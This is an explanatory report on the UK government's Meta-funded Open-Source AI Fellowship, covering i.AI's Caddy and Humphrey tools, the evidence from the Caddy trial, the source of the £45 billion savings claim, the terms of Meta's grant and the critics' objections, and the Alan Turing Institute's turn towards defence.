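# The UK government's Meta-funded Open-Source AI Fellowship

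## The fellowship in brief and the government AI team behind it

The Open-Source AI Fellowship is a 12-month scheme that places AI specialists inside the UK government to build software that anyone may use and change. The government announced it in July 2025 and presented the first fellows on 27 January 2026. Meta funds the scheme with a $1 million grant, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research charity, runs it. According to the government's 27 January press release, *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, some fellows would develop models that analyse images and videos to help councils decide which infrastructure to repair first. Others would build AI that runs offline or within secured networks for defence and national security teams that handle sensitive data. The government also mentioned public safety but did not describe a specific tool for it.

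### The ministry, the team, the institute and the company

The scheme was first based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry then responsible for AI and for the government's own digital services. DSIT was created in February 2023, as an MP noted at a House of Commons hearing. After the 2024 general election, ministers decided to make it the "digital centre of government". According to DSIT's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence*, three teams moved there from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister: the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI).

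The fellows join i.AI, the government's in-house team for building AI tools. It began in the Cabinet Office in late 2023. Two years later it was part of GDS, according to *The United Kingdom is building AI for the public good* (California Department of Technology, 2026), an account of a talk by Liam Wilkinson, i.AI's head of AI incubation. In *How to build an AI team in government*, Wani (2026) says the team has about 60 people and presents it as a success for other countries to copy. Wani worked with Wilkinson on the playbook that the essay summarises, so this praise is not independent.

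Six months into the fellowship, i.AI's place in government became uncertain. On 22 July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* set out the end of DSIT and the division of its functions among other departments. AI adoption across the public sector went to the Cabinet Office, and GDS went to the culture and media ministry. The fact sheet doesn't mention i.AI, which belonged to GDS but worked on AI adoption, so either destination would make sense. In August, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking ministers where DSIT's teams had gone. She said in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) that the distribution reported by the press "remains unconfirmed".

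The Alan Turing Institute (the Turing) is the UK's national institute for data science and AI. A group of universities and a public research council founded it in 2015, and it is legally a charity. Meta's grant goes to the Turing, which delivers the programme. The institute changed leaders while the scheme was getting under way. Jean Innes was chief executive in July 2025, and Mark Girolami was acting chief executive by January 2026.

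Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It also develops AI models, and from 2023 it let outsiders download its main family of models, Llama. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, hoped the fellows would "help show just how valuable open-source AI can be to governments", according to *UK’s best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the UK government press release that launched the scheme on 11 July 2025.

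### Closed models, open weights and open-source tools

Kaplan's phrase "open-source AI" covers two different things, and a good deal of the argument about the fellowship turns on keeping them apart.

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private. When someone asks ChatGPT a question, for example, the text goes to computers controlled by OpenAI, which send back an answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights under a licence of its choice. Anyone can download one of the smaller Llama models and run it offline on a good laptop.

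An open-source tool is software, such as the Firefox web browser, whose developers publish the code and let others use, change and share it. It may contain no AI at all, or it may use an open or closed model. For example, a programmer can publish all the code for an office assistant that sends every question to a closed model in another country. Knowing that a tool is open source is therefore not enough to know where its data goes.

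The government argues that open-weight models let departments process secret documents on their own machines, without sending them elsewhere. In July 2025 it gave the examples of translation for national security and assistants that could help emergency responders or hospital staff when the network fails. Engineers can also retrain a model, for example on British planning law, and keep using that version for as long as they like, whatever the original developer does next.

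According to the July press release, open models "could reduce costs to the taxpayer when using AI widely". The saving depends on wide use. A closed provider usually charges for each use, whereas a department running an open model pays no such fee but has to buy or rent machines and employ people to look after them. If that fixed yearly cost is *F*, the provider's price per query is *p*, and the department's own running cost per query is *c*, running the model in-house is cheaper only when the number of queries in a year exceeds *F*/(*p* − *c*). With a fixed cost of £500,000 and a saving of a penny a query, the department would need 50 million queries a year to break even. A tool for a few hundred analysts would never reach that volume, although its users might still want to run the model in-house for secrecy.

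Dependence on suppliers has become a larger part of the argument since the launch. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in July 2025, wanted the fellows to "develop sovereign capabilities" in national security and critical infrastructure. A year later, Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* made the wider case that relying on a few firms weakens the government's bargaining position on price, discourages competition, and gives attackers a single point of failure. The article's examples are data platforms, office software and cloud services, so its case applies to AI models only by analogy, though the analogy seems fair.

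However, the strongest models are usually closed, so a department that insists on open weights often has to accept a weaker one. It also has to maintain its own tools, which the British state is badly placed to do. DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) reported that half of the public sector's digital and data recruitment campaigns had failed in 2024, that technical architects earned 35% less than in private firms, and that the average contractor cost three times as much as a civil servant. A fellowship is one way round the pay problem for 12 months, but someone has to maintain the tools after it ends.

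The government has not committed itself to open models alone. In the press release that introduced the fellows, it also announced that Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, would help it build an assistant for job seekers.

### What i.AI had built: Humphrey and Caddy

i.AI already had several products when Meta's grant arrived. The best known was Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants named after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the permanent secretary in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*. London Daily's *UK Government Introduces 'Humphrey' AI Tools to Enhance Civil Service Efficiency* lists the main tools at its launch in January 2025. Consult sorts the thousands of replies that a public consultation can attract and displays the results on a dashboard. This work had been taking months and costing about £100,000 per consultation. Redbox prepares briefings, Parlex analyses decades of parliamentary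 debate, and Lex helps with legal research.

i.AI also made a note-taking tool, Minute, which turns a recorded conversation into a written summary. It shows what open code can do for a government. The Ministry of Justice took a copy of Minute and developed it into a separate product for probation officers, Justice Transcribe, as i.AI recounts in *Building better frontline services*. By October 2025 the ministry had extended that version to 1,000 officers, and early results pointed to a 50% cut in the time they spent on notes. The housing and local government ministry is adapting Minute again for councils.

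Caddy, by contrast, originated at Citizens Advice, a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that help people with debt, benefits, housing and legal problems. In many offices, a trainee or volunteer talks to the client and takes difficult questions to a supervisor. When supervisors were busy, clients had to wait for answers. The branch for Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, in Greater Manchester, developed Caddy with i.AI to reduce these delays.

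Suppose a client rings about a letter from a debt collector. The adviser types the question into Caddy, which sits inside the office software the charity already uses, such as Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Caddy first identifies the topic, a step i.AI calls "semantic routing" in its project summary, *Caddy*. Systems of this kind compare the meaning of the question with a set of topics and select the guidance that fits. Caddy then searches a short list of trusted sources. Stanford Law School names two in its account of the project, GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own knowledge base. A language model drafts an answer from the passages the search found and shows where each part came from. A supervisor approves or corrects the draft, and the adviser then explains the answer to the client.

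Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. A model given the relevant guidance produces fewer false statements than one that relies only on its training. It can still misinterpret a passage, and the search can fetch the wrong page, so the supervisor matters. In SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice described a system in which supervisors check every draft. i.AI's more recent wording is looser, with human checks "when needed", so some offices may have relaxed the rule.

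### The Caddy test

The government used Caddy as its main example when it launched the fellowship. It said early tests across 1,000 calls showed that the assistant could halve response times, that 80 per cent of its answers needed no revision, and that advisers using it were twice as confident of giving accurate answers.

Andreas Varotsis, i.AI's head of AI capability, was closer to the test and described the last result differently. He reported that advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely *to say they were confident* as advisers in a control group, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. If 30% of the control group and 60% of the Caddy group had said they were confident, for example, the ratio would be two, even if no adviser felt twice as confident as before. Varotsis also reported that advisers were one and a half times more likely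 *to say* they could resolve the client's problem, but in i.AI's project summary this became one and a half times more likely to resolve it.

Accounts of the time saving also differ. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six offices that cut the response time from 10 minutes to 4 (a drop of 60%, though the same account calls it 50%). i.AI also gives four minutes as the time needed to draft, check and return an answer. The starting point is less certain, because the government said the response time halved, which would put it at about eight minutes.

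i.AI calls the test a randomised controlled trial, which is a better design than most government AI pilots can boast. If chance decides who gets the tool, the two groups of advisers should be alike on average in skill and in the calls they take. A large difference in speed or confidence between them then probably comes from Caddy. This is decent evidence that the tool made work quicker in the offices that tried it.

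It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. The 80% figure measures how often supervisors approved answers, and they were working under time pressure and could miss an error in a fluent draft. Nobody has reported how many answers from an experienced human colleague would pass the same check unrevised. That comparison matters by i.AI's own standard, because *i.AI's approach to evaluation* defines quality as accuracy "compared to a human performing the same task". Advisers knew whether they had the tool, so enthusiasm for something new may have raised the confidence they reported. The published results also do not cover what happened to the clients, such as whether the debt advice proved sound or the benefit claim succeeded.

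A full evaluation report could settle some of this, but none appears to be public. i.AI has released what it calls initial results, without the size of each group, the share of confident advisers in either, or any margin of error. Varotsis said the results were "not perfect" but "suggest that Caddy works".

No outside body seems to have evaluated Caddy since then. The most thorough published test of an i.AI system is i.AI's own study of Medguard, a prescription safety project. The team had hoped to build a tool for pharmacists but found the available data too poor, so it instead measured how well an AI system could review real NHS records. Clinical experts checked 277 cases. The system detected every known prescribing problem but raised false alarms for 17% of patients, and it found all the relevant issues and recommended the right actions in only 46.9% of cases. Its failures came mostly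 from poor reasoning about the particular patient rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The system would have scored perfectly on detection alone, which is a reason to evaluate Caddy on more than its approval rate.

MPs have raised the same point about other official figures. In a March letter, *AI efficiencies* (2026), a House of Commons committee asked how officials had arrived at the "curiously specific" claim that AI saves each worker 26 minutes a day, and presumed that the workers had supplied the numbers. Three months later, GDS conceded part of the difficulty in *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026), its review of the government's showcase AI projects. It reported that teams had struggled to show value early on, that scaling beyond pilots was slow, and that departments kept doing similar work in parallel.

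By then Caddy's status was unclear. In spring 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, told MPs that DSIT had closed its pilots of Caddy, Redbox, Parlex and Medguard, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). Murray wrote that several had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms". Consult and Extract, which digitises old planning documents, would continue. Yet in September i.AI's website still listed Caddy as live in more than 40 Citizens Advice offices, with over 70 more on a waiting list. The listing is unlikely to be just out of date, since it calls Keir Starmer the former prime minister and so was edited that summer. Most likely, DSIT stopped its own pilot while Citizens Advice kept using the tool, which it had helped to build.

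If so, Caddy shows an advantage of open code, which can outlast its sponsor's support. Murray's reason for the closures is less encouraging for the fellows. Commercial products had overtaken several of i.AI's tools within about 16 months of Humphrey's launch, and the fellows have 12 months to build theirs.

### The £45 billion

At the fellowship's launch in July 2025, the government wrote that using open-source models could "help unlock up to £45 billion in productivity gains ...". That would be a very large return next to a $1 million grant, and the figure needs to be traced to its source.

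The figure comes from DSIT's *State of digital government review*, published in January 2025. The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right* reports that the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered the review for the government. The review estimates that the state would gain "over £45 billion per year" in savings and productivity benefits, or 4–7% of public sector spending, if it digitised its services to their full potential. That includes replacing paper forms with web pages as well as using AI.

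Officials broke down the £45 billion figure in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks accounts for £36 billion, moving services online for £4 billion, and reducing fraud through digital checks for £6 billion. (The parts add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.) Analysts had studied the Civil Service in detail and then scaled the results up to the whole public sector. A "sizable proportion" of the benefits would be cashable, meaning that budgets could fall; the rest would be staff time freed for other work. The £45 billion does not subtract the substantial investment the government expected to need first, the amount of which it had not yet worked out.

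Feryal Clark, then the minister for AI and digital government, gave further details in a letter to Onwurah's committee in April 2025. Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* reports that the £36 billion for automation was the cautious end of a range of up to £72 billion. Adding the two smaller items brings the top of the range to £82 billion, or about 7% of public spending if £45 billion is 4%. The words "up to" in the fellowship's press release therefore presented a low estimate as a maximum. Clark could give no date for the savings and said only that they would come "over the long term".

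Laura Gilbert, who used to run i.AI, had by then been blunter with MPs, calling the method "perfectly good" but the result "a guess". She said some gains would come easily, but much of the total lay in many small projects that might each take a year and a half of investment to save 1%, and would occupy people who could be doing something else. She doubted that anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, objected at the same hearing that AI had become "synonymous with savings" when better design and ordinary digital services could also deliver some of them. Onwurah was worried about the missing timetable and the reliance on extrapolation.

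The criticism grew stronger in June 2026, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026). According to Beyond the Vote's summary, the committee named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and used the £45 billion claim as its example.

Ministers had defended the £45 billion savings figure mainly by claiming less for it. Clark's letter included a commitment to strengthen the method and an intention to publish peer-reviewed findings. An MP asked why the savings were missing from the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets. Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, called the figure "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", in an answer that Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reproduces. He pointed to a separate requirement that every department find savings of at least 5% by 2028–29. The Treasury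 was therefore not budgeting on the £45 billion when Jones answered, nine days before the fellowship's press release repeated the figure.

A more basic problem with applying the estimate to the fellowship is that none of its three items separates AI from other software, or open models from closed ones. A council that automated its paperwork would count equally towards the total whether it used Llama or a closed model. The government has not published an estimate of what open models in particular would add, or of what a handful of fellows might contribute in a year.

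## July 2025: Meta's grant, its terms and the objections to it

On 11 July 2025 the government invited AI specialists to apply for a Meta-funded "tour of duty" in Whitehall, starting in January 2026. Meta (2025) illustrated its announcement with a photograph of Joel Kaplan beside Peter Kyle and two people from the Turing: Douglas Gurr, the chair of its trustees, and Hushpreet Dhaliwal, its deputy director for defence and security. Dhaliwal's presence made sense, since both announcements put translation for national security high among the possible projects.

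### The call for applicants

The Alan Turing Institute ran the competition. Its *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) describes the scheme as a pilot "delivered in partnership between Meta, DSIT and the Turing". The institute wanted people who knew how to build specialised AI models and secure computer systems, and had already released working products.

Applicants had to work for a UK organisation and hold a contract that ran beyond the fellowship. They would spend the year on secondment to DSIT. Their employer would keep paying them and claim back their actual salary costs, up to £85,000 a year.

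These conditions excluded freelancers, people between jobs and the many university researchers whose contracts last only a year or two. Under the cap, a university could recover all of a lecturer's £60,000 salary, but a company that paid an engineer £130,000 would have to cover £45,000 itself and manage without the engineer for a year. Few companies would do that unless they expected to gain something from having an employee inside government.

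The Turing gave the scheme four aims: to keep talented AI researchers and engineers in Britain and advance their careers, to make the government better at using open-source technology, to produce "high-profile" open-source projects for public use, and to help people move between the Civil Service and outside jobs. The published aims include no targets. An outsider could check fairly easily whether the projects exist by looking for the code, but would need several years of staff records to judge the first or last aim.

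The call repeated the government's three examples: secure translation, planning tools, and offline help for emergency and NHS staff. These have different technical requirements. A translation system for intelligence analysts can run on a large machine in a secure building, but an assistant for a paramedic in a power cut has to fit on a battery-powered device. The difficulty with a planning tool is keeping it up to date, because a model trained on 2025 law will keep giving answers based on that law after Parliament changes it, unless someone retrains the model or connects it to a search of current legislation.

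The UK government promised in its notes to editors that the fellowships would last 12 months, "during which all use cases will be developed, announced, and open-sourced". That sets a deadline of about January 2027 for every use case.

It is also hard to reconcile with the subject matter. "Use case" could mean the code, the trained model or only a description of the task. A team could publish all of these for a planning tool, because planning law is public. But if a fellow retrained a translation model on intercepted messages, publishing the new weights might reveal some of the messages, because language models can memorise and reproduce passages from their training data. The fellow could release the surrounding code and withhold the weights. Other governments could then reuse the software but would have to redo the training themselves.

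### What $1 million pays for

The grant was worth about £750,000 at the time, according to TechMarketView's *UK Government launches $1m AI fellowship* (2025). That would cover nearly nine fellows for a year at the maximum of £85,000 each. Five fellows at that rate would cost £425,000, leaving £325,000 for other expenses, while ten would cost £850,000, more than the grant.

This is only an illustration, because neither Meta nor the government has published a budget. It is also unclear what "salary costs" covers. If it includes the employer's national insurance, which in 2025 was 15% of pay above £5,000, a salary of about £74,500 would reach the cap, or a lower salary if pension contributions also count. The Turing also had to run the competition and administer the payments, and someone had to provide the fellows with computers powerful enough for AI work. Either the grant covers these costs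 and supports fewer people, or public money is meeting part of them.

The number of places is also uncertain. Particle.news' *UK Launches Meta-Funded Open-Source AI Fellowship to Modernize Public Services* gives it as ten, but that page is an automated digest of other outlets' reporting. The government's release and the Turing's summary of the call give no figure, and Kaplan wrote only of "a number of AI experts". The grant could have paid for ten places if claims averaged no more than £75,000 and none of the money went on administration. That is possible for a group drawn mostly from universities, but ten seems more likely to be the maximum than the planned number.

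### "Llama 3.5"

The government's release said fellows would use "open-source AI models like Meta's Llama 3.5", but Meta never released a model of that name. Meta's *Versioning, updates and migration*, a guide for software developers, covers Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and then Llama 4, with no 3.5 in between. Llama 3.5 was not on its way in July 2025 either, since Llama 4 had already been out for three months, according to Reuters' *Meta releases new AI model Llama 4*.

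Several outlets, including TechMarketView, repeated the mistake, and ITPro's *The UK government is working with Meta* expanded it to a "Llama 3.5 range". City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line* named Llama 4 instead. Kaplan, who presumably knew the company's products, wrote "Llama" without a number. The mistake was most likely a slip for 3.3, perhaps influenced by two better-known products that did carry the number, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

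The error is small, but the choice between the real models would have mattered to the fellows because the models need very different amounts of memory. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion weights. The two versions of Llama 4 have 109 billion and 400 billion. Each uses only 17 billion for any one request, which saves computing time, but Meta warns that the machine still has to load every weight. If engineers compress each weight to half a byte, a common way to fit a model on cheaper hardware, the three models need roughly 35, 55 and 200 gigabytes. The smallest would fit on a powerful workstation and the largest would need a server. Whoever wrote the release had evidently not worked through such details with an engineer, which suggests that the technical plan was still loose six months before the start.

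### Meta's case for the scheme

In *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent*, Kaplan argued mainly that open models would give the government control. It would own anything the fellows built with them and would not be tied by contract to the provider of a closed model. Kaplan also repeated the government's points about secrecy and retraining, and hoped that outsiders would "challenge civil service orthodoxy".

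In February 2026 the law firm CMS repeated in *UK deploys AI experts to upgrade public services and boost national security* (2026) that the government would keep full ownership of the technology. But the government can own only what the fellows add. If they retrain a Llama model on planning decisions, the result still consists largely of Meta's weights, and a ministry that used it would still be bound by the conditions of Meta's licence. Meta's help page for developers, *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, has an entry for people who are unsure whether the licence and a separate acceptable use policy permit what they want to do, and the answer specifically addresses government agencies.

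For the same reason, many software developers object to Meta's use of the term "open source". The usual definition requires a licence that lets anyone use the software for any purpose, but Llama's licence restricts some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British body that promotes open technology, said the models do not qualify, according to ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper*. In Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims*, Brock complains that the licensing breaks key principles of open source and creates needless friction for developers. She was responding to a Meta-sponsored Linux Foundation paper on the benefits of open-source AI, not to the fellowship. Her objection also applies to the fellowship, since the government called Llama open source in its first description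 of the scheme.

Kaplan's claim about lock-in holds up better. A department can keep a model it has downloaded or replace it with a rival's, though switching takes some work. Meta tells developers who move from Llama 3 to Llama 4 that they may have to rewrite their prompts, test whether similar questions still get consistent answers, and be ready to go back to the old version. Moving to another company's model would take at least as much work. For a small tool that might mean a few weeks, far less than the years departments spend moving off old databases.

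### The Social Market Foundation report

As evidence, Kaplan cited a report that Meta had launched the week before with the Social Market Foundation, a cross-party British think tank. *Keeping the door open* (Robinson, 2025) was published on 3 July. Kaplan said it showed that the government could get better value, more strategic autonomy, stronger security auditing and more public legitimacy if it treated open-source AI as a genuine option.

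Kaplan did not say who had paid for the research, but it was very probably Meta, which jointly launched the report and was already a sponsor of the think tank. *Transparency of funding* (Bertram, 2025) reports that Meta gave between £40,001 and £50,000 in the first 11 months of 2024. In it, Theo Bertram, the foundation's director, writes that sponsors help to identify subjects but that the research and recommendations are always the foundation's own. The Social Market Foundation's *Financial Statements* (2025) set out the same policy, under which sponsors sign agreements that protect editorial independence and each publication names its sponsor.

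Sponsorship of research and events brought in £1.08 million of the foundation's £1.13 million income in the year to March 2025. Meta's competitors also fund it. Amazon was in the same band as Meta in 2024, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave between £10,001 and £20,000, and three of those four companies had supported an earlier report on computing capacity. Because the foundation has sponsors on both sides of the argument over open models, it has little reason to favour either side in general, but sponsors can still influence which questions it studies. Meta had an obvious interest in a report about open models, as did Amazon, which rents out computers, in one about computing capacity.

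Quinn reports in *Open Source AI Vital to Public Sector Tech Adoption, Says Think Tank* that Robinson wanted open models to be "part of the menu" and did not ask for them to replace closed ones. Besides the case for keeping sensitive records in-house, Robinson argued that outside experts could check open models for security flaws and biases, and that public bodies could reuse one another's work and avoid some service charges.

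Robinson also sent freedom of information requests to departments. DSIT and the Home Office replied that they were already building or using open-source AI, while the Cabinet Office, the Foreign Office and the Treasury said they had no current or planned uses. A week later the government announced that a Cabinet Office team was using the newly open-sourced Caddy. Both statements could be true if the team's version of Caddy relied on a closed model, or if the team started using it after the department replied. Either way, the replies are a useful check on the launch publicity, which gave the impression that the government was already well advanced in adopting open-source AI.

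Kaplan left out the obstacles that Robinson had found. Public bodies coordinated poorly, which undermined the savings from reuse, and they struggled to hire and keep people with the necessary skills. They also tended to fund one-off projects, which suit open-source software badly because it needs continual upkeep. The report's last criticism also applies to the fellowship, which is a one-off project with a fixed end. Meta had launched the report in support of open-source AI a week before it funded the fellowship.

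The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a more lasting arrangement, in which the government would set up a national open-source AI lab. The lab would be modelled on the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models for dangers. It would adapt open models for particular sectors and build shared components for departments, such as safety filters and test suites. Its permanent staff could also maintain tools after the people who wrote them had left.

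Robinson's report was one of several studies of open-source AI connected to Meta. Another was the Linux Foundation paper, and Drummond, who works at the research company Public First, describes a survey of businesses that Public First carried out for Meta to inform a further report. A minister who read several of these studies and noticed that they agreed would have less independent evidence than it seemed. The connection to Meta doesn't make the findings wrong, and providers of closed models pay for research too.

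### The critics, and the government's other AI agreements

Meta had been promoting Llama to the British state before it offered the grant. In late 2024 it held its first European hackathon, a short programming contest, and asked more than 200 programmers to find uses for Llama in UK public services. One senior executive said the event had "focused on the priorities of the Labour party", according to the news report *Meta pushes AI bid for UK public sector forward*. The speakers included Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, and the AI minister, Feryal Clark, who said government could adopt AI "such as Meta's open-source model".

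The launch attracted only mild criticism, most of it anonymous. City AM cited unnamed critics who thought a company with Meta's market power and record on data privacy was an awkward partner for a government seeking sovereign AI. City AM also warned against "simply replacing one form of vendor lock-in with another". The named people who praised the scheme were Kyle, Kaplan and Jean Innes of the Turing, who all represented parties to it.

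Sharper criticism came six months later, after the government had presented the fellows and confirmed the defence work. Booth (2026), in the Guardian article *Ministers accept $1m from Meta to fund defence and security AI*, reported warnings that the government was "alarmingly close" to American technology companies. Foreign corporate funding is more contentious for defence than for planning delays and call centres, which the government had talked about alongside security in July.

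Campaigners had been more worried in July 2025 about a different agreement, with Google. In the week the fellowship launched, Kyle told a Google Cloud conference in London that the company would help public bodies replace their old computer systems, which he called a "ball and chain". Google would provide some cloud and AI services free, including to the NHS. City AM reported campaigners' fears that this could hand a US company "the keys to the data kingdom".

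The government signed memorandums of understanding with two other AI developers, Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI ten days after it launched the fellowship. Both were non-binding statements that the parties would work together, including on uses of the companies' AI in public services. Neither was a purchase contract.

Kyle told the Google conference that suppliers offering good technology at a good price would get "access to the biggest client in the country", ITPro reported. Shearer and Davies object to this kind of bargain in the political journal Renewal. They argue that a partnership is neither equal nor desirable if the state uses its powers mainly to help large companies make money, and give Microsoft and the investment firm BlackRock as examples. Because they are criticising Labour's approach to AI as a whole, their argument applies to the fellowship only if Meta gains something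 comparable from it.

The fellowship has one clear advantage over Google's offer, which is that a department running Llama on its own machines sends Meta no records and owes it no fees that could later rise. A hospital that accepts free cloud services stores its records on the provider's computers, and moving them out costs more the longer it stays, so the provider can charge accordingly when the free period ends. Worries about "the keys to the data kingdom" therefore largely don't apply to the fellowship, provided that the fellows run the models locally, which the terms allowed but did not require.

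### How the money could influence the government

The remaining objections concern influence, which can take several forms.

One concern is access. Meta neither employs the fellows nor pays them directly. The Turing receives the money and each fellow's employer claims a share, so Meta has no obvious way to reward or punish an individual fellow. But the Turing's call describes Meta as a partner in delivering the scheme, which implies more than providing money, and neither the call's summary nor the government's release explains that role. It could involve a seat on the selection panel or nothing beyond a launch event. Some coordination certainly took place, because the two announcements of July 2025 share several passages almost word for word, including the one on the £45 billion estimate.

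But Meta was large enough to have ministers' attention already, and it had brought Clark to its hackathon before it gave the Turing anything. The grant probably earned it a little more goodwill and a photo opportunity.

Familiarity with one supplier is a more practical concern. Engineers who spend a year with Llama learn its quirks and write their tests around it, and the next team is likely to copy their work. Meta gives the weights away, so it would earn no licence fee, but it would gain users, some influence over technical standards, and an official example to show other governments. The government gave Meta a head start by naming no other developer's model in the launch release.

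The terms partly answer this objection. Fellows may use any open model, and TechInformed reported that they would open-source all their tools for reuse, so an outsider could replace Llama. But this works only if the fellows design their software so that the model can be replaced. The government could have asked each team to test models from at least two developers and publish the comparison. This would have taken little effort and shown whether teams used Llama on its merits or out of habit. Neither the release nor the Turing's summary mentions such a requirement.

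A sponsor can also steer a scheme by choosing the problems it tackles. The safeguard against this is stronger because, according to the release, departments identify the problems fellows work on. But Meta and the Turing had already settled the type of solution. A department with a problem best solved by a closed model, or by simplifying a form, would have no reason to bring it to this fellowship. The scheme is therefore likely to produce examples of open models succeeding, but unlikely to show where they are the wrong choice.

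The most serious worry is that a ministry that accepts help from a company might hesitate to regulate it. In July 2025 DSIT was responsible for online safety law, which applies to Facebook and Instagram. Later, while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, the government promised to restrict social media for under-16s. Starmer had summoned executives from Meta and four other companies and told them "things can't go on like this", according to Morningstar's *UK government vows restrictions on social media for under-16s*. This counts against the worry, although one prominent decision made under heavy public pressure is weak evidence about less visible ones. The £750,000 grant probably didn't change either kind of decision.

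Requiring fellows to have a job elsewhere gives them some independence, because they can return to that job whatever Meta thinks of their work. The rule was not designed for that purpose. DSIT's own fellowship, which seconds policy experts part-time and has no connection with Meta, has a similar condition because a secondment needs an employer. The rule also brings in the employer's interests. A fellow might come from a company that sells AI services to government, and would spend a year learning what departments need. As summarised, the eligibility rules would not have excluded someone from Meta's own British business.

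Rules on conflicts of interest should deal with such cases. People on secondment to the Civil Service normally have to follow its code of conduct and declare outside interests. The Turing's summary of the call doesn't mention conflicts of interest and leaves the full eligibility criteria to a longer document. Declarations would in any case address only individual conflicts, such as a fellow owning Meta shares, and not the incentive for both the Turing and DSIT to keep a sponsor happy enough to pay for a second year.

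In November 2025, the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at the University of Cambridge advised the government to build partnerships around knowledge transfer and joint development, so that Britain gains capacity of its own and not just access to today's products. It also recommended support for open-source AI. The fellowship follows this advice fairly well. It pays British employers for British-based staff, who work on government problems and can take what they learn back to their old jobs. A year of free cloud services would add much less to Britain's capacity. Whether the Civil Service itself learns anything depends on how closely its permanent staff work with the fellows, which the published terms do not cover.

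The same study puts the UK's AI investment at £2 billion. Meta's grant is less than 0.04% of that, so the government could have paid for the fellows itself and avoided the dispute. The United States has for years paid federal salaries to members of the Presidential Innovation Fellows and the US Digital Corps, the two programmes TechInformed compared with the British one. Neither Kyle nor the Turing explained in July 2025 why a scheme meant to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies needed funding from one.

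## January 2026: the fellows, their host institute and their assignments

Between the two announcements, the Turing lost its chief executive and dropped most of its research projects. Kyle had written to Gurr, the chair of its trustees, at the start of July 2025. On 7 July, four days before the fellowship's launch, Villegas (2025) reported in *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* that Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders suited to that work.

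### The Turing's turn towards defence

Kyle's letter tied further government investment to "delivery of the vision" it set out, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. It also raised the possibility of a review of the institute's long-term funding in 2026. The trustees could hardly ignore the condition, because the previous government had given the Turing £100 million in 2024, more than a hundred times the value of Meta's grant. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that employees alleged Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding. Their allegation is blunter than the letter, in which Kyle also supported paying for the reforms, but it is a fair reading of the condition.

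The institute was in trouble well before Kyle wrote. In 2024 UK Research and Innovation, the state body that funds research, reviewed the Turing and found "a clear need" for its governance and leadership to change. At the end of that year 93 employees signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership team. Innes told the Financial Times in March 2025 that the institute had to concentrate on a few practical problems, and in April Girolami, its chief scientist, said it would take forward only 22 of its 104 projects.

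The Turing's April plan to keep 22 of its 104 projects meant parting with 82. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* credits Kyle's letter, sent three months later, with a transformation in which the institute closed, spun out or completed 78 projects. Unless the two counts cover different things, the institute had planned a cut of about that size before the letter. Kyle probably had more effect on what the remaining projects were for than on how many there were.

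In August employees complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates British charities, and alleged a "toxic internal culture". An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) dismissed them as aggrieved because the institute had cut their projects and put their jobs at risk. It also cited complaints from researchers and former staff that the Turing had done little for British AI and had failed to prepare the government for major advances. Some of the August complainants may well have been motivated by the threat to their projects and jobs, but the funding body, which had no jobs at stake, had also found fault with the leadership in its review.

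Asked in the House of Lords whether cyber-defence would displace other AI research, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the government that the reforms would build on the Turing's "existing strengths" (Lloyd, 2025, *Alan Turing Institute*). Kyle had been more direct in his letter, writing that the institute's non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus.

The Turing agreed to the demand on 15 August. Innes stepped down in September, saying the institute's transformation was concluding, and Girolami later became acting chief executive. The trustees asked Blythe Crawford, a former Royal Air Force commodore, to advise on how the institute could best support the government's plans for AI in defence and intelligence. Before Crawford finished, the Turing announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utility networks from cyber attacks.

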